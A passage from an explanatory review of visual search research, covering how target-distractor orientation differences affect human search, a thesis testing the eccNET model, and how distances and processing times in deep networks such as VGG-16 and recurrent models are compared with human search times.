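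In both experiments with bars, the target differed from the most similar distractor by 20 degrees. Testing a single angle cannot show whether eccNET, like people, becomes faster as the target becomes more distinct. In *Exploring a Specialized Eccentricity-Based Deep Neural Network Model to Simulate Visual Search*, Jain (2025) re-ran the experiments and then tested the model at other angles.

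## The angle between target and distractors

A straight bar looks the same after half a turn, so its orientation has a range of only 180 degrees. Take a target at *a* degrees from vertical and a distractor at *b* degrees, with both values between −90 and 90. Their angular separation is

$$\Delta = \min\big(|a-b|,\; 180-|a-b|\big)$$

Bars at 60 and −75 degrees are separated by 45 degrees, because |*a* − *b*| is 135 and 180 − 135 is 45. The largest possible separation is 90 degrees, for bars at right angles.

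Human search seems to follow the same scale, even for shapes with a top and a bottom. Wolfe (1999) found in *Which end is up?* that a target at right angles to the distractors was easier to find than an upside-down one, although the upside-down target was rotated twice as far. The processes that guide search apparently register an object's axis but not which end is up.

### How separation affects human search

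People find a bar more easily as the angle between it and the distractors grows. *Search efficiency as a function of target saliency* (Liesefeld, Moran and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments that varied this angle between blocks of trials. As the angle grew, search slopes changed smoothly from steep to flat, with no angle at which one kind of search suddenly replaced another. Responses kept getting faster even after the slopes had become flat, so a search with a slope of zero can still become easier.

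At intermediate separations, the slopes were flat when a target was present and steep when it was absent. Liesefeld and colleagues suggest that people decide when to give up based on the hardest targets in the block, not the average ones.

Noise can explain the smooth change without assuming two kinds of search. As the angle between target and distractors grows, d-prime for each bar rises, so the noisy observer described earlier loses less accuracy when bars are added.

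Besides causing crowding, spacing can distort these slopes by changing how much the target contrasts with nearby items. Liesefeld and Müller (2019), in *A theoretical attempt to revive the serial/parallel-search dichotomy*, point out that a target's visibility depends partly on this contrast. In the 2016 experiments, Liesefeld and colleagues packed the bars into rings and added rings to make larger displays, which kept the spacing constant. They also moved the whole arrangement around the screen so that the target's average distance from the point of gaze was the same at every set size.

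The smallest angle that allows efficient search varies. Nothdurft (1992), in *Feature analysis and the role of similarity in preattentive vision*, showed three observers a field of short lines for 100 ms. Lines in a bar-shaped region had a different tilt from the rest, and the observers reported whether the region was vertical or horizontal. When the lines outside the region were all parallel, a difference of less than 20 degrees was enough for 75% correct answers, and one observer needed less than 10 degrees.

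People need a much larger angle when the distractors are tilted to both sides of the target. Kong, Alais and Van der Burg (2017), in *Orientation categories used in guidance of attention in visual search can differ*, showed 24 lines for one second and asked whether the target line had a small notch. Half the distractors were tilted clockwise from the target and half anticlockwise by the same amount. For a target at 45 degrees, 48 people needed an average separation of 33 degrees to be right about 67% of the time, which is halfway between guessing (50%) and their best accuracy (only about 84%).

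### Why equal separations are not equally hard

Swapping the target and distractors changes the difficulty of the search, even though the angle between them stays the same. In *Asymmetries in Oriented-Line Detection Indicate Two Orthogonal Filters in Early Vision*, Foster and Ward (1991) measured how much a line had to differ in orientation from a background of parallel lines before people noticed it. The necessary difference was smallest for vertical and horizontal backgrounds and grew roughly in proportion to the background's tilt away from those orientations.

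Foster and Westland (1995), in *Orientation Contrast vs Orientation in Line-target Detection*, measured the effect more finely. Ten people saw 20 lines for 40 ms, then a short blank, then a pattern that prevented further inspection. The researchers tested separations of 10, 20 and 30 degrees against 36 background orientations, with about 250 target trials for each combination. D-prime rose with separation. At every separation, it was highest when the background was vertical or horizontal, but a vertical or horizontal target gave no such advantage.

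Foster and Ward explained their results with two kinds of filter in early vision, one most responsive to lines near vertical and the other to lines near horizontal. A filter's response drops to half its maximum about 30 degrees from its preferred orientation. If the response follows a bell curve, it is 2 to the power −(*x*/30)², where *x* is the distance from the preferred orientation. For a separation of 30 degrees, this gives:

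| Search | More useful filter | Response to target | Response to a distractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted line among vertical lines | Horizontal | 0.063 | 0.002 | 32 |
| Vertical line among tilted lines | Vertical | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The tilted target stands out because the horizontal filter hardly responds to anything else in the display. This advantage depends on most of the noise coming from the background lines. The filter's response to the target is weak, at 0.063, and enough noise within the filter would hide it.

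Foster and Westland report that an earlier neural-network analysis of natural images produced two components with tuning similar to these filters. People find a tilted target among vertical bars more easily than a vertical target among tilted bars. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite bias in eccNET, although the earlier analysis suggests that a network trained on photographs might share the human one.

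Image statistics may not fully explain the asymmetry in people either. Foster and Westland describe experiments by other researchers in which it became much weaker when observers lay on their backs. Nearly all of the change came from faster searches for a line aligned with the body among tilted lines. Lying down does not change the images a person has learned from, so the sense of balance and posture, which eccNET does not model, must contribute something.

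### Mixed distractors

When the distractors have several orientations, the angle between the target and the nearest distractor predicts difficulty poorly. Wolfe and three colleagues argued in 1992 that people use broad categories of orientation. According to *Categorical grouping is not required for guided conjunction search*, which summarises that work, a target is easy to find if it is the only item that is "steep", "shallow", "tilted left" or "tilted right".

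Kong and colleagues discuss a telling pair of searches from the 1992 study, in which positive angles mean a tilt to the right:

| Target | Distractors | Separations | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | 10° and 90° | 40° and 60° | Efficient |
| −20° | 20° and −80° | 40° and 60° | Inefficient |

The two displays differ only by a 10-degree rotation, so the angles between the lines are the same in both. In one display, the target is at −30 degrees and is the only line tilted left. In the other, the target is at −20 degrees, and one kind of distractor shares its steepness while the other kind also tilts left.

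Kong and colleagues object that the searches also differ in linear separability, meaning whether a single cut on the orientation scale can divide the target from all the distractors. A cut at −20 separates −30 from 10 and 90, but no single cut separates −20 from both −80 and 20. But orientations form a circle, and rotating a display does not change how they are arranged on it. The two searches differ in separability only if the scale has ends, which here lie at horizontal. Putting the ends there already gives horizontal a special status, much as the categories do for some orientations.

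Kong and colleagues made every display linearly inseparable to avoid the problem. The angle needed between target and distractors was smallest for vertical and horizontal targets, larger for targets at 45 degrees and largest for those at 15 and 75. They concluded that there are four categories, with strong ones at vertical and horizontal and weak ones at the two diagonals. This conclusion needs some caution, because people made the most errors on diagonal targets when the angle was large, which would fit Foster and Ward's two filters better.

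Kong and colleagues argue that only the necessary separation reflects the guidance of attention. In their third experiment, people who could set a bar accurately to 45 degrees from memory tended to need less separation. The correlation was 0.29, so memory for the angle accounted for about 8% of the variation in how much separation people needed.

Nothdurft explains the effect of mixed distractors without using categories. In his experiments, observers found a target quickly only if its contrast with its neighbours exceeded the general variation in the display. When neighbouring lines throughout the field differed in orientation by more than 30 degrees, observers usually could not reliably identify a bar-shaped region, even if the lines on either side of its border differed by 90 degrees.

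### eccNET at three separations

Jain's master's thesis at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi tested whether eccNET is sensitive to the angle between target and distractors. The target was a bar at 60 degrees, the distractors differed from it by 15, 30 or 45 degrees in either direction, and there were 5, 10 or 15 bars. The model's reaction time depended on set size when the difference was 15 degrees, but was about the same for every set size when it was 30 or 45 degrees.

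A simple example shows how a gradual change in similarity could produce this result. Suppose the network has units tuned to all orientations, each with a bell-shaped response that halves 30 degrees from its peak. If the model multiplies the responses to two bars and adds up the products, the match between target and distractor, relative to the target's match with itself, is

$$M(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta^2/(2\times 30^2)}$$

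A distractor's match to the target is 0.92 at 15 degrees, 0.71 at 30 and 0.46 at 45. If differences in position and blur change each match by up to 10%, a distractor can outscore the target at 15 degrees but not at 30. The gaze always goes to the highest score, so at 30 degrees it reaches the target in one step, however many bars there are.

Once eccNET finds the target in one fixation, its reaction time is as short as it can be, so a larger separation cannot make it faster. But people keep getting faster as the separation grows, even after their slopes are flat. eccNET could therefore match the human slopes at large separations and still fail to reproduce how reaction time changes with angle.

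Jain also tried targets at 0, 30 and 60 degrees among uniform distractors, and the model was again sensitive to the angle between them. She chose these angles because she read Wolfe's 1999 paper as placing efficient search between about 15 and 90 degrees. eccNET's inefficient search at 15 degrees is at the edge of that range, where small differences between displays could change the result. A finer series of angles, like the one Nicholson and Prinz used for a rotated T, would show whether the model shifts from inefficient to efficient search as smoothly as people do.

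The distance between the target and its nearest distractor, measured in pixels, had no clear effect on the number of fixations. Jain cautions that the displays may have been too simple to reveal an effect.

It is unclear how much the distractors' orientations varied within a display. The thesis describes the distractors as bars of different orientations and sorts the results by the angle between the target and its nearest distractor, but the individual displays it discusses each have only one distractor angle, either 45 or 75 degrees. This matters because, in human research, a separation of 30 degrees is ample when the distractors are parallel but may be too little when they tilt both ways.

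### People with new or blurred sight

Jain compared the model with patients from Project Prakash, which combines research with charitable surgery for children in India who were born with cataracts. The patients did the search task before surgery or between soon after it and more than a year later. Some people with normal vision did the task wearing goggles that blurred their sight to 20/500, so they had to be 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight can see at 500 feet.

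The patients were less accurate than the people with goggles. The patients' accuracy varied with angular separation but not with set size, and it showed no clear relation to the distance between the target and its nearest neighbour. Jain takes the lack of a set-size effect as a sign of parallel search.

That conclusion does not follow, because the display stayed on the screen until someone responded. A person who checked the bars one by one could be as accurate with 15 bars as with 5 by taking longer. Accuracy is a good substitute for reaction time only when the display is brief. The scores were also imprecise for any one person, who had only 10 trials with a target at each set size. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the standard error of a score based on 10 trials is

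$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13 percentage points. Averaging over a group reduces this error, but a modest effect of set size could still escape notice.

Reaction times would have been more informative, but Jain considers them unreliable. The participants pointed at a bar, and an experimenter judged whether it was the right one and then pressed a key. The experimenter's delay would not affect the slope if it were constant, but it would if pointing gestures were harder to judge in crowded displays.

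Neither accuracy nor time therefore gives a trustworthy comparison between people and the model. The human data consist of accuracies, but eccNET makes no errors, and the human times include the experimenter's time as well as the participant's. The study does show that the angle between target and distractors affects both people and the model. This is a weak resemblance, since almost any model that compares shapes will confuse bars more often when their angles are closer.

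### Changes to the model

Jain then altered eccNET to see whether it would behave more like the patients. Earlier research had found that people who have recently gained sight tend to see objects as broken into too many pieces. Jain therefore changed the width of the blocks that the pooling layers summarise, normally two values near the centre of gaze. A width of three made no difference. A width of one changed the reaction times for the 60-degree target, but Jain does not consider this setting computationally plausible and draws no clear conclusion from it.

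She has good reason to be cautious, because a block one value wide does not summarise anything. If the blocks still start two positions apart, the layer discards three of every four values, so the change removes information instead of dividing the image into finer pieces. Blurring the displays before giving them to the model would imitate poor eyesight more directly.

Jain next weakened inhibition of return, the rule that stops the gaze from going back to places it has visited, because patients have a poor visual memory soon after surgery. Reducing the rule's "size" from 10 to 5 and then to 1 did not noticeably change reaction times.

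This does not show that memory is unimportant in patients' searches. If the setting is the width of the area that the model rules out after each fixation, a smaller value does not erase its record of earlier fixations. Losing that record would also have little effect at 30 and 45 degrees if the model goes almost directly to the target. It could lengthen only the searches at 15 degrees, where the model fixates several distractors.

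Jain also reduced the batch size, the number of images a program processes together, from 150 to 50. She meant this to represent less visual experience, and it too had almost no effect. Batch size can change what a network learns during training, but eccNET uses weights that VGG-16 has already learned, so a different batch size should not change its fixations unless the network is retrained. Training it on fewer or blurrier photographs would better test the effect of less visual experience.

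### A result that did not replicate

Before running the new task, Jain repeated the published experiments on search asymmetry. Four gave results similar to the originals, but the search with uniform bars did not. In the published results, eccNET's reaction time rose with set size for a tilted bar among vertical ones and stayed flat for a vertical bar among tilted ones, whereas in Jain's run it rose for both.

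The discrepancy does little to weaken the main claim of Gupta and colleagues, because this was already the one experiment of six in which eccNET disagreed with people. It matters more for Jain's own study, because these displays, with target and distractors 20 degrees apart, are the most similar to hers. If her run is right, eccNET searches inefficiently at 15 and 20 degrees and efficiently at 30, so the change would happen somewhere between 20 and 30. The published result does not fit this pattern, because eccNET found one of the two targets efficiently at 20 degrees.

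Jain changed no settings and could not explain the difference, but she suggests unreported starting values or differences between computers as possible causes. Neither is an obvious cause of such a large change. eccNET has fixed weights and always chooses the highest point on its map, so identical images should produce nearly identical fixations.

Another possibility is that the two studies used different versions of the model. Jain describes eccNET as combining the target's features with a map of how conspicuous each part of the image is, whereas the first version of the paper by Gupta and colleagues used only the target's features. Conspicuousness affects searches among uniform bars more than most other searches. Running both versions on the images that Gupta and colleagues released would show whether this explains the discrepancy.

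### Finding the odd one out

Jain identifies another difference between the human task and the model's. The people were told to find the odd bar out, while eccNET received a picture of the target. To find an odd bar, a person has to compare the bars with one another, whereas the model only has to compare each bar with the picture. The target was at 60 degrees throughout, so people could also have learned what to look for, but the task did not require it.

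A second task from the same project would make the comparison fairer. The target picture stays on the left of the screen while people search for it among 3, 6, 9 or 12 pictures on the right. Jain's version of the model could not handle the colour or size of these images, so as a first step she converted them to greyscale and marked the target's location by hand.

Alternatively, researchers could keep the odd-one-out task and change the model. A saliency model doesn't need a picture of the target, because it highlights whatever differs from its surroundings. Orientation is a natural test, since Nothdurft found that local contrast determines which lines people notice. But most saliency models would probably do badly, because nearly all of those tested in *Do Saliency Models Detect Odd-One-Out Targets?* responded poorly to a single odd item.

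Those tests also affect how to interpret eccNET. Gupta and colleagues tested a baseline that used only conspicuousness, Graph-Based Visual Saliency, and concluded from its failure that a search model needs to know the target's features. But the baseline could have failed because it measures conspicuousness badly. A later finding of theirs supports this reading, because eccNET's result for uniform bars went in the same direction as humans' when it used a map that favoured rare responses.

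Saliency research also offers better human data on the effect of contrast. In *Psychophysical evaluation of individual low-level feature influences on visual attention*, Berga, Fdez-Vidal and colleagues (2018) recorded the eye movements of 34 people looking at 230 artificial images. In the search tasks, the target differed from the distractors in orientation, colour, size or another simple property, at seven levels of contrast. People saw the target beforehand and responded by looking at it for one second, or by pressing a key if they could not find it.

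The eye tracker recorded when the gaze reached the target, so the times did not depend on an experimenter's judgement. Both the type of feature and its contrast affected where people looked. Because the set includes several contrasts for each feature, researchers can test whether a model finds an obvious target and also whether the target becomes more prominent on the model's map at the contrasts where people's eyes reach it sooner.

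## Predicting human search times from similarity inside the network

A network can also predict search times without a simulated gaze or even a search display. Researchers give it two pictures separately and record the outputs of every unit in one layer. Each picture then becomes a list of numbers, *a*₁, *a*₂, … for one and *b*₁, *b*₂, … for the other. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Euclidean distance:

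$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

If similarity in the network matches similarity as people perceive it, people should take longer to find one picture among copies of the other when *d* is small than when it is large.

### Turning search time into a distance

Search time falls as two pictures become less alike, while the distance between their representations in the network rises. Researchers therefore use the reciprocal of search time as a measure of dissimilarity. A search that takes 0.5 seconds gives a dissimilarity of 2 per second, and one that takes 2 seconds gives 0.5 per second.

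Arun (2012), in *Turning visual search time on its head*, proposed this measure after an experiment with tilted bars, in which search time did not have a straight-line relation to similarity. A later review, *Using compositionality to understand parts in whole objects* (Arun, 2022), gives a reason to prefer the reciprocal. Many models of decisions assume that evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. If the evidence grows at a steady rate *s* and the threshold is *θ*, then

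$$\text{RT} = \frac{\theta}{s} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{\text{RT}} = \frac{s}{\theta}$$

The reciprocal is then proportional to the strength of the signal that distinguishes the target from the distractors. Arun also prefers search to similarity ratings, because raters have to invent the scale and may judge what the pictures mean instead of how they look.

The reciprocal of search time behaves like a distance in other ways too. In *Predicting how surface texture and shape combine in the human visual system to direct attention*, Pramod and Arun measured it for targets that differed from the distractors only in texture or only in shape. A weighted sum of the two values explained 83% of the variance in searches where the target differed in both.

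The same paper raises two objections. First, the reciprocal of reaction time changes with set size even when the target and distractors stay the same. In the conjunction task of Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz, the average times of 510 ms for 3 items and 645 ms for 18 give dissimilarities of 1.96 and 1.55. Second, reaction time includes the time to choose and press a key. If this takes 0.4 seconds, searches with reaction times of 0.5 and 1 second have reciprocals of 2 and 1, but the time spent searching is 0.1 and 0.6 seconds, a sixfold difference. The measure therefore understates the differences between easy searches.

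### Ranking 26,675 pairs of objects

In 2016, Pramod and Arun used the reciprocal of search time to compare 19 computer models with people. They combined 32 experiments in which 269 people had searched for one object that differed from 15 identical ones. People pressed a key to show whether the odd object was on the left or the right. The 2,801 objects ranged from abstract silhouettes to photographs of animals and tools, and the experiments gave dissimilarities for 26,675 pairs.

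The best single model was VGG-16. Its distances correlated with the human dissimilarities at 0.68, before any adjustment to fit the human data. The older models, which compared pixels, outlines, edges or texture statistics, also correlated positively with human dissimilarity, but less strongly.

No model could reach a correlation of 1, because the human data contain noise. To estimate the limit, called the noise ceiling, Pramod and Arun split the people into two random groups, whose dissimilarities had a correlation of 0.84. The average over everyone is more reliable than the average over half of them, and a standard correction raises the figure to

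$$r_c = \frac{2 \times 0.84}{1 + 0.84} \approx 0.91$$

VGG-16 therefore accounts for 0.68²/0.91², or about 55%, of the explainable variance. When Pramod and Arun gave more weight to the features that best predicted human dissimilarity and tested the result on held-out pairs, the share rose to 63%. A weighted combination of all 19 models reached 68%.

The remaining errors followed a pattern. People found symmetric objects more distinct than almost all the models predicted, so searches involving them were faster than expected. People also found pairs more distinct than predicted when one object was much larger than the other, although the combined model largely corrected this error. They found mirror images, two views of the same object, and objects that shared parts more alike than the models predicted. These patterns did not appear when Pramod and Arun used half of the people to predict the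 other half, so the patterns reflect something the models lack.

VGG-16 therefore ranks searches by difficulty much as people do, but it may not use the same features. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, warn that a network which recognises objects by texture can still predict the responses of a visual system that relies on shape, because texture and shape are usually correlated. They recommend experiments that change one property at a time, and have published 30 sets of images for such tests.

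### Perceptual effects as comparisons of distance

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations between brains and deep networks*, had already run a series of such tests. They restated known effects in perception and neuroscience as claims that one distance is larger than another. If people find the pair with distance *d*₁ easier to tell apart than the pair with distance *d*₂, a human-like network should give a positive value for

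$$\frac{d_1 - d_2}{d_1 + d_2}$$

They tested five networks trained on ImageNet (VGG-16, AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152) and a VGG-16 with random weights. Six of the 13 effects in their summary have a human benchmark from visual search:

| Effect | Human search | Random VGG-16 | Five trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber's law | Ease depends on the relative difference in line length, not the absolute one | No | Yes |
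| 3D shape | Drawings of boxes are easier to tell apart than flat patterns with the same difference | No | No |
| Occlusion | A partly covered shape is hard to find among uncovered ones | No | No |
| Depth ordering | A square covering a disc is hard to find among discs covering squares | No | No |
| Object parts | An object cut at a natural joint is harder to find among intact copies than one cut elsewhere | No | No |
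| Global advantage | A change in overall shape is easier to find than a change in the small shapes that form it | Yes | No |

The trained networks reproduced only one of these six. They did better on the other seven effects, where the comparison data came from similarity ratings, object naming or recordings from monkey neurons. All five networks showed five of those effects, including one in which left-right mirror images are represented as more alike than upside-down ones. This is consistent with the 2016 finding about mirror images, because a network can put left-right reflections closer together than upside-down ones and still put both too far apart.

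Most of the search effects in the table concern depth or the structure of objects, and a network that names objects in photographs may not need to represent either. Jacob and colleagues suggest that networks might acquire these properties if they had to judge three-dimensional shape or identify parts. The difference between the two groups of effects therefore does not mean that search data are especially hard to match.

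The network had a global advantage with random weights but lost it after training. Jacob and colleagues speculate that training on ImageNet favors fine detail because 90 of its 1,000 categories are dog breeds. They did not test this by training the network on categories that look very different from one another.

Even the one success is uncertain. Under Weber's law, lines of 1 and 2 cm are as easy to tell apart as lines of 2 and 4 cm. Jacob and colleagues tested whether distances in the network correlated more strongly with relative than with absolute differences in length. Biscione and colleagues point out that this is a weaker test than checking whether equal ratios give equal distances. The effect also appeared only in late layers, and the corresponding test with brightness gave inconsistent results.

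Whether a network fails to match people depends partly on which layer is examined. Jacob and colleagues counted an effect as present only if it appeared in the last fully connected layer, which feeds into the network's choice of category. In one of their tests of object parts, VGG-16 matched people in its intermediate layers but not in later ones. Biscione and colleagues tested 15 newer networks and instead reported the layer with the largest effect. By that standard, the networks treated a partly covered shape as similar to the complete one, as people do, although the results varied between layers. Newer networks may be better at this, but choosing the layer with the largest effect also makes a positive result more likely.

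### Similarity in searches among photographs

Odd-one-out searches with identical distractors can measure only the similarity between target and distractors. In Duncan and Humphreys's theory, search also becomes harder when the distractors differ from one another. In *Visual search and real-image similarity*, Petilli, Rodio and colleagues (2024) tested both parts of the theory with photographs, using a network to measure similarity.

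The network was VGG-F, which has five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and a final classification layer. As its measure of similarity, the study used the cosine of the angle between two lists of outputs:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions, even if one has much larger values.

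Petilli and colleagues chose 24 ImageNet categories, such as pencil boxes and earphones, and took one target and 16 sets of three distractors from each. The sets combined four levels of similarity to the target with four levels of similarity among the distractors. All the similarities, measured in the first fully connected layer, were between 0.55 and 0.75. This let them separate the effects of the two kinds of similarity, which usually vary together because distractors that all closely resemble the target must also resemble one another.

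Forty people completed 51 sessions online. They saw the target before each block of trials, then reported whether it was present among 3, 6 or 9 photographs. The larger displays repeated the same distractor images. The photographs lay along part of a circle with constant spacing, which avoided the crowding that affects many set-size experiments. The sessions included 19,584 trials with a target and as many without.

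People took longer when the distractors were more like the target and when they were less like one another. Both effects were stronger in larger displays. The results support the theory for photographs, with a measure of similarity that does not come from human judgements of the same images.

The two kinds of similarity worked best at different depths of the network. Petilli and colleagues compared the layers with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that is lower when a statistical model fits better and includes a penalty for extra terms. This table gives the average improvement from adding each kind of similarity, using its best layer:

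| Similarity added | Best layer, target present | AIC reduction | Best layer, target absent | AIC reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to distractors | First fully connected | 597 | First fully connected | 2,387 |
| Distractors to one another | Fifth convolutional | 177 | Fourth convolutional | 537 |

Similarity to the target predicted search times almost as well when measured in the second fully connected layer as in the first. Similarity among distractors gave similar results in the fourth and fifth convolutional layers. Petilli and colleagues suggest that people reject groups of distractors using fairly coarse features, and need more detailed ones to check whether an item is the target.

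This interpretation goes beyond the data, because total reaction time does not separate the time spent guiding attention from the time spent checking an item. Petilli and colleagues acknowledge that eye movements or brain recordings would separate the two better. They also selected the photographs by their similarity in the first fully connected layer, which may have put the other layers at a disadvantage. The result for distractors is therefore more convincing than the one for targets, because the convolutional layers did better for distractors despite this selection.

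The effects were small for individual trials. With the best layers, similarity to the target uniquely explained 1.4% of the variance in reaction time when the target was present and 6.2% when it was absent. Similarity among distractors explained less than 0.1% and 0.6%, respectively. Together with set size and the interactions, the two similarity measures explained 3.5% and 11%.

These percentages cannot be compared with the 55% for VGG-16 in the 2016 study, because that study predicted average times for pairs of objects. A single reaction time also depends on luck, such as whether the observer looks at the target first. This may be why similarity predicted the times better when there was no target and people had to reject everything in the display. The small percentages mean that the network's measure would poorly predict how long one person takes on one trial.

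### Adding dots that make search faster

A search can become faster when every item gains the same extra part. The psychologists Pomerantz and Portillo showed people four panels with one dot each and asked them to pick the panel whose dot was in a different place. They then added a dot at the same position in all four panels. The new dot by itself did not indicate which panel was odd, but it formed a pair with the original dot, and the pair in the odd panel might be closer together or slope in a different direction. Psychologists call such properties emergent features because they belong to the arrangement and not to any single dot.

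People responded 0.38 seconds faster when the added dot made the panels differ in the distance between dots, and 0.22 seconds faster when it made them differ in orientation. They responded 0.36 seconds faster when two dots were added so that the three dots formed a straight line in some panels but not in others.

Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, tested 16 networks on 500 sets of such dot patterns. They measured the Euclidean distance between two single-dot images, then added the same dot or dots to both and measured it again. A human-like network should give a larger distance the second time.

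In the output layer of most of the convolutional networks trained on labelled photographs, adding dots made the images more distinct for proximity and straight lines. About half of the networks showed the same effect for orientation. The effects ranked in the same order of size as in people. But the early layers showed almost no effect, and in the middle layers the added dots made the images less distinct.

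Pooling may contribute to the reversal. Suppose a block of values contains the original dot in one image but not in the other, so its maximum is 5 in the first and 0 in the second. If the added dot falls in that block in both images, the maximum becomes 5 in both, and the difference disappears. Later layers can recover the difference only if other units have kept information about the arrangement.

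The effect appears late in these networks, which is a problem for them as models of human vision. Psychologists generally think that grouping happens before recognition and helps the visual system identify objects. Brain imaging links the human effect to regions that respond to shape, which come at an earlier stage than those that identify objects. In most of the networks, by contrast, the advantage appeared only in the layer that assigns the category. AlexNet was an exception, since its other fully connected layers showed it too. Biscione and Bowers therefore suggest that the type of layer may matter more than its position.

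The match was weaker for more complex shapes. Networks trained on labelled photographs consistently showed the human effect in their output layers for three of the five sets of line drawings in which an added part had helped people most. Only three of the 16 networks showed it for all five. In nearly every network, an added part also helped in at least one of the five sets where it had slowed people down most. Across all 17 sets, no network's effects correlated significantly with the human ones at the 1% level.

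The result also depends on the distance measure. When cosine similarity replaced Euclidean distance, the advantage became much weaker and sometimes reversed. The network must therefore encode part of the advantage in the overall strength of its responses, which cosine similarity ignores. Biscione and Bowers prefer Euclidean distance because later layers use response strength. Jacob and colleagues, however, got similar results with several measures, so the choice matters more for some effects than for others.

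Biscione and colleagues' toolbox includes the dot patterns and code for generating new versions of them. Researchers can use the code to vary the size and colour of the dots and test whether a network's advantage remains.

### One distance, two kinds of search

A network's distances can match the ranking of human search times without showing how people search. Suppose an observer checks *n* items one at a time, and needs *k*/*d* seconds to judge each one, where *k* is a constant and *d* is the distance between target and distractor. Another observer examines all the items at once and responds when the evidence reaches a threshold *θ*. On average, their search times are

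$$\text{RT}_{\text{one at a time}} = \frac{n+1}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{d} \qquad\qquad \text{RT}_{\text{all at once}} = \frac{\theta}{d}$$

At any fixed set size, the reciprocal of search time is proportional to *d* for both observers. All displays in the 2016 study had 16 items, so a perfect correlation would have fitted both observers equally well.

Adding items would distinguish the two observers, because only the first observer's search time grows with *n*. The network's distance cannot predict this growth because it is computed from two pictures rather than a whole display. Petilli and colleagues varied the set size, but they estimated its effect by fitting a statistical model to the human reaction times. The network's similarities were the same for 3 photographs as for 9.

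A distance also cannot predict a search asymmetry. The distance between a tilted bar and a vertical one is the same in both directions, so the method predicts equal times for finding a tilted bar among vertical ones and a vertical bar among tilted ones. eccNET can produce asymmetries from the same kind of features because it multiplies them instead of measuring a distance. Whether a network reproduces an asymmetry therefore depends on both its features and the rule researchers use to turn them into a search time.

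## Networks whose processing takes time

Unlike a distance between two pictures, the processing time of a network that works on the whole display could grow with the number of items, which would produce a search slope by itself. Researchers have built networks with variable processing times in two ways. Some use a recurrent network, which updates its state over many steps, and treat the time its uncertainty takes to fall as its reaction time. Others use an accumulator, which adds up noisy evidence from a network until the total reaches a threshold.

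Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* that an accumulator takes longer because it has to average away more noise, whereas their recurrent network takes longer on a difficult image because the image needs more computation.

### Running until the answer is clear

Their network, which later papers call BLNet, has seven convolutional layers. Each layer receives the output of the layer below and its own output from the previous step. At every step, the network gives a probability *p*ᵢ to each possible answer. Spoerer and colleagues measured its uncertainty as the entropy of these probabilities:

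$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The network averages its probabilities over the steps so far and stops when the entropy of this average drops below a threshold. The number of steps is its reaction time. With two possible answers, the entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely, 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 0.9, and 0.08 bits when one has a probability of 0.99. A lower threshold makes the network slower and more accurate.

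Twenty people sorted 96 photographs of objects into animate and inanimate. When trained on ecoset, a photograph collection meant to resemble what people see, the recurrent network predicted the participants' reaction times better than every feedforward network in the comparison. One of those feedforward networks did the same sequence of computations but had separate weights for every step. But the average of the other participants' times predicted a person's times better than the recurrent network did. The recurrent network also had only eight steps, so it could produce only eight different times.

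### The area under the uncertainty curve

Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, wanted a finer measure of reaction time. The usual way of training a recurrent network needs memory for every step, which limits the number of steps. It also tends to make the network reach its answer at the last step for every image. The researchers instead used a training method that rewards the network for settling into a stable state. Their network could then run for 40 steps, or 80 in one task, and settle earlier on easier images.

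The network also produces amounts of evidence instead of probabilities. In the standard version of this method, each of the *K* possible answers has a value *α*, which is 1 plus the evidence for it, and the uncertainty is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{K}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

With two answers and no evidence, the uncertainty is 2/2 = 1. With 18 units of evidence for one answer, it is 2/20 = 0.1. The substitute for reaction time is the area under the curve of uncertainty over time:

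$$\xi = \int_0^T \varepsilon(t)\,dt$$

Suppose the uncertainty stays at 1 and then drops to 0.1. The area is 10 + 30 × 0.1 = 13 if it drops after 10 of 40 steps, and 31 if it drops after 30.

The area under the uncertainty curve does not show when the network would respond. A constant uncertainty of 0.325 over 40 steps also gives an area of 13, although the network never becomes as sure as in the first example. Goetschalckx and colleagues found that uncertainty often stayed high to the end for ambiguous images. A large area can therefore mean a slow decision or no clear decision.

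They trained a separate network for each of four tasks, without using any human reaction times:

| Task | Correct answers on validation images | Correlation with human times |
|---|---|---|
| Are two dots on the same object? | 98% | 0.31 |
| Which of two baskets will a falling ball land in? | 84% | 0.31 |
| Does a path connect two points in a maze? | 99% | Not compared directly |
| Is a scene natural or man-made? | 83% | 0.19 |

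A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation in human times, and one of 0.19 for about 4%. The match was clearer when the researchers changed one property at a time. In the dot task, people take longer when the dots are farther apart along the object, probably because attention has to spread from one to the other. In the network, activity started at the dots and gradually filled the object. The network's metric was higher for distant dots, curved paths and narrow parts of an object, as expected from human times.

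The maze results are closer to the questions psychologists ask about search. The metric rose with path length (*r* = 0.84), and people also take longer on longer paths. But junctions along the path slow people down and had no detectable effect on the network. Goetschalckx and colleagues suspect that the network can explore many paths at once. A network that does this might also examine 18 items as quickly as 3, so recurrence does not guarantee a search slope.

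### When extra steps are worth their cost

A recurrent network can also learn how long to spend on each image. In Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, the training penalised a network for errors and for time. Their network runs for five steps and decides how much weight *w* each step has in the final answer. The time used is the average step under these weights:

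$$\text{time used} = \sum_t w_t\, t$$

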